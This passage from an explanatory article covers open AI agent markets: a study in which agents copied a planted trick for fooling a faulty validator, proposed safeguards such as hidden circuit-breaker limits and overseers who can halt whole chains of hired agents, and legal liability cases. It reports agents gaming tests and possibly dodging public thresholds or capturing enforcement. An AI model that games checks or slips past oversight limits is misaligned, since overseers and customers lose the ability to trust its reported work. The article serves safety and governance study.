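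The "accepted" label is a worry for open markets because agents could interpret a payment or a high score the same way. They might then copy another agent's trick for fooling a validator before anyone notices. A permanent public record could make this worse by keeping the trick visible, although blockchains usually store payments and scores rather than whole programs. A network could follow Vaid's suggestion to mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

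The study doesn't show that open markets are more prone to this than companies. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and they shared records of their work, which makes them more like one company's team than competing sellers in an open market. Competing sellers often hide their methods, so their agents may have less to copy. They may also use different models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

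Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The agents had no deposits or customers to lose. Participants in real markets have both, but they can also make money by finding loopholes. Bittensor's subnet owners, for example, learned to exploit the Taoflow rule without help from AI agents.

### Safeguards that need someone in charge

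Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards in case AGI emerges from a patchwork of agents. They think rules for a market may be easier to enforce than rules for the inside of one model's "mind", because overseers can see the agents' transactions. They don't expect any single safeguard to be enough, so they combine many and hope these won't all fail together.

Networks could automate parts of several safeguards:

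| Safeguard | What a network could automate | What someone would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Giving each agent a key that nobody can forge | Who legally owns the agent, and whether to let it in |
| Deposits | Holding the money and confiscating it | Whether the agent was malicious or careless |
| Circuit breakers | Raising fees or pausing trade after a sudden jump in activity | What went wrong, and when to restart |
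| Activity records | Preserving entries that nobody can alter | Whether the entries are true and complete |
| Insurance | Collecting premiums and making payments | Which agents are too risky, and which claims are valid |

Fees are the easiest safeguard for a token network to adopt. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents fill with repetitive summaries, which makes it slower and less useful for everyone. They would charge an agent a high fee if its entry was 95% redundant and a low fee if it added something new. They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction to discourage agents from flooding one another with requests.

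Deposits are already common on token networks, but they deter only people who have more to lose than to gain. A seller may forfeit a $1,000 deposit if criminals are offering $50,000.

Identity is a bigger problem. Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory that links every agent to a verified person or company before it can trade. That would make it much easier to find the seller in the hospital example, but the market would no longer be permissionless.

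They also want authorised overseers who can stop an agent and any work it has passed to others. If an agent hires ten others, and each of those hires ten more, stopping only the first leaves 110 running. The overseers therefore need a record of who hired whom and the power to interrupt all of them. If the agents run on strangers' machines, the overseers need those strangers to cooperate.

Some safeguards also need secrecy. If agents know that 1,000 transactions a minute will trigger a pause, they can stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend hidden limits that change over time. A smart contract's rules are normally public, so someone would have to keep the limits outside the contract.

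Insulation may be the most difficult safeguard for a token network to adopt. Tomašev and colleagues propose separating the market from the open internet and the financial system, and having people approve important actions. But anyone can trade a token network's currency for ordinary money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that a crisis in a partly open agent market could spread to the real economy, though it also considers a completely sealed market useless.

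Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure", and warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and turn it against everyone else. They work for Google DeepMind, which could afford certificates and audits more easily than a lone developer, though they say that disclosure rules shouldn't overburden small firms. Bittensor already has emergency controls similar to those in their plan, held by three people. It could give these controls to a more accountable group, but removing them completely would leave it without this protection.

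### Who is legally responsible

The law still applies to a network without an owner. The best-known American case involves Ooki DAO, which ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. The company behind the platform had handed control to token holders in 2021, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) saw as an attempt to avoid enforcement. In September 2022, the CFTC fined the company and its two founders $250,000 and sued the DAO, delivering the papers through a help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum.

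A federal judge in California ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which the CFTC could sue much as it would a company. He told the agency to serve the two founders, as token holders it could identify. In June 2023 he fined the DAO $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to close. The ruling is a weaker precedent than a contested one would be because the DAO itself never defended the case, although several outside groups argued against the CFTC's approach.

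Other courts have gone further towards holding members personally responsible. In March 2023 another California judge let a lawsuit over a $55 million theft from the same project continue on the theory that token holders with voting rights were partners in a business. In November 2024 a judge let a similar claim proceed against Lido DAO and three of its large investors. Both were early rulings, and neither judge had decided that anyone must pay.

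The theory matters because each member of a general partnership can be liable for all its debts. If a network's service caused $10 million of damage to a hospital, someone with $500 of tokens could in principle owe the whole amount. The CFTC counted people as members of Ooki DAO if they voted, and one of its commissioners objected that this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Since 2024 Wyoming has let some DAOs register as nonprofit associations, which protects their members from personal liability. None of these cases was about harm caused by AI.

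The European Union's AI Act places its duties on particular people and organisations. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, when a group develops a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, but it can be the group itself.

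For Covenant-72B, that would most likely be Covenant AI, which organised the training and released the model, rather than the strangers who lent their machines. The training used about five times the 10²³ operations at which the guidelines normally treat a language model as general-purpose AI, but only about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes a "systemic risk" and adds stricter duties. Because Covenant published the weights under an open licence, it would probably be exempt from some of the paperwork, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training text.

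Regulators would find it much harder to apply the Act to a model that anonymous people trained and released without a coordinator. European companies that built the model into their products would have their own duties, but regulators might not find anyone to hold responsible for the model itself. The guidelines also generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing requests usually takes far less. Covenant's chat training used about 1% as much text as its main training run.

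Buterin would put much of the liability on users, because they decide what to do with an AI. He accepts that some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a disaster, so he would also consider holding developers and the companies that host models responsible. His most unusual idea is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the hospital could have to pay. That seems harsh, but it would give every hospital a strong reason to fix its software.
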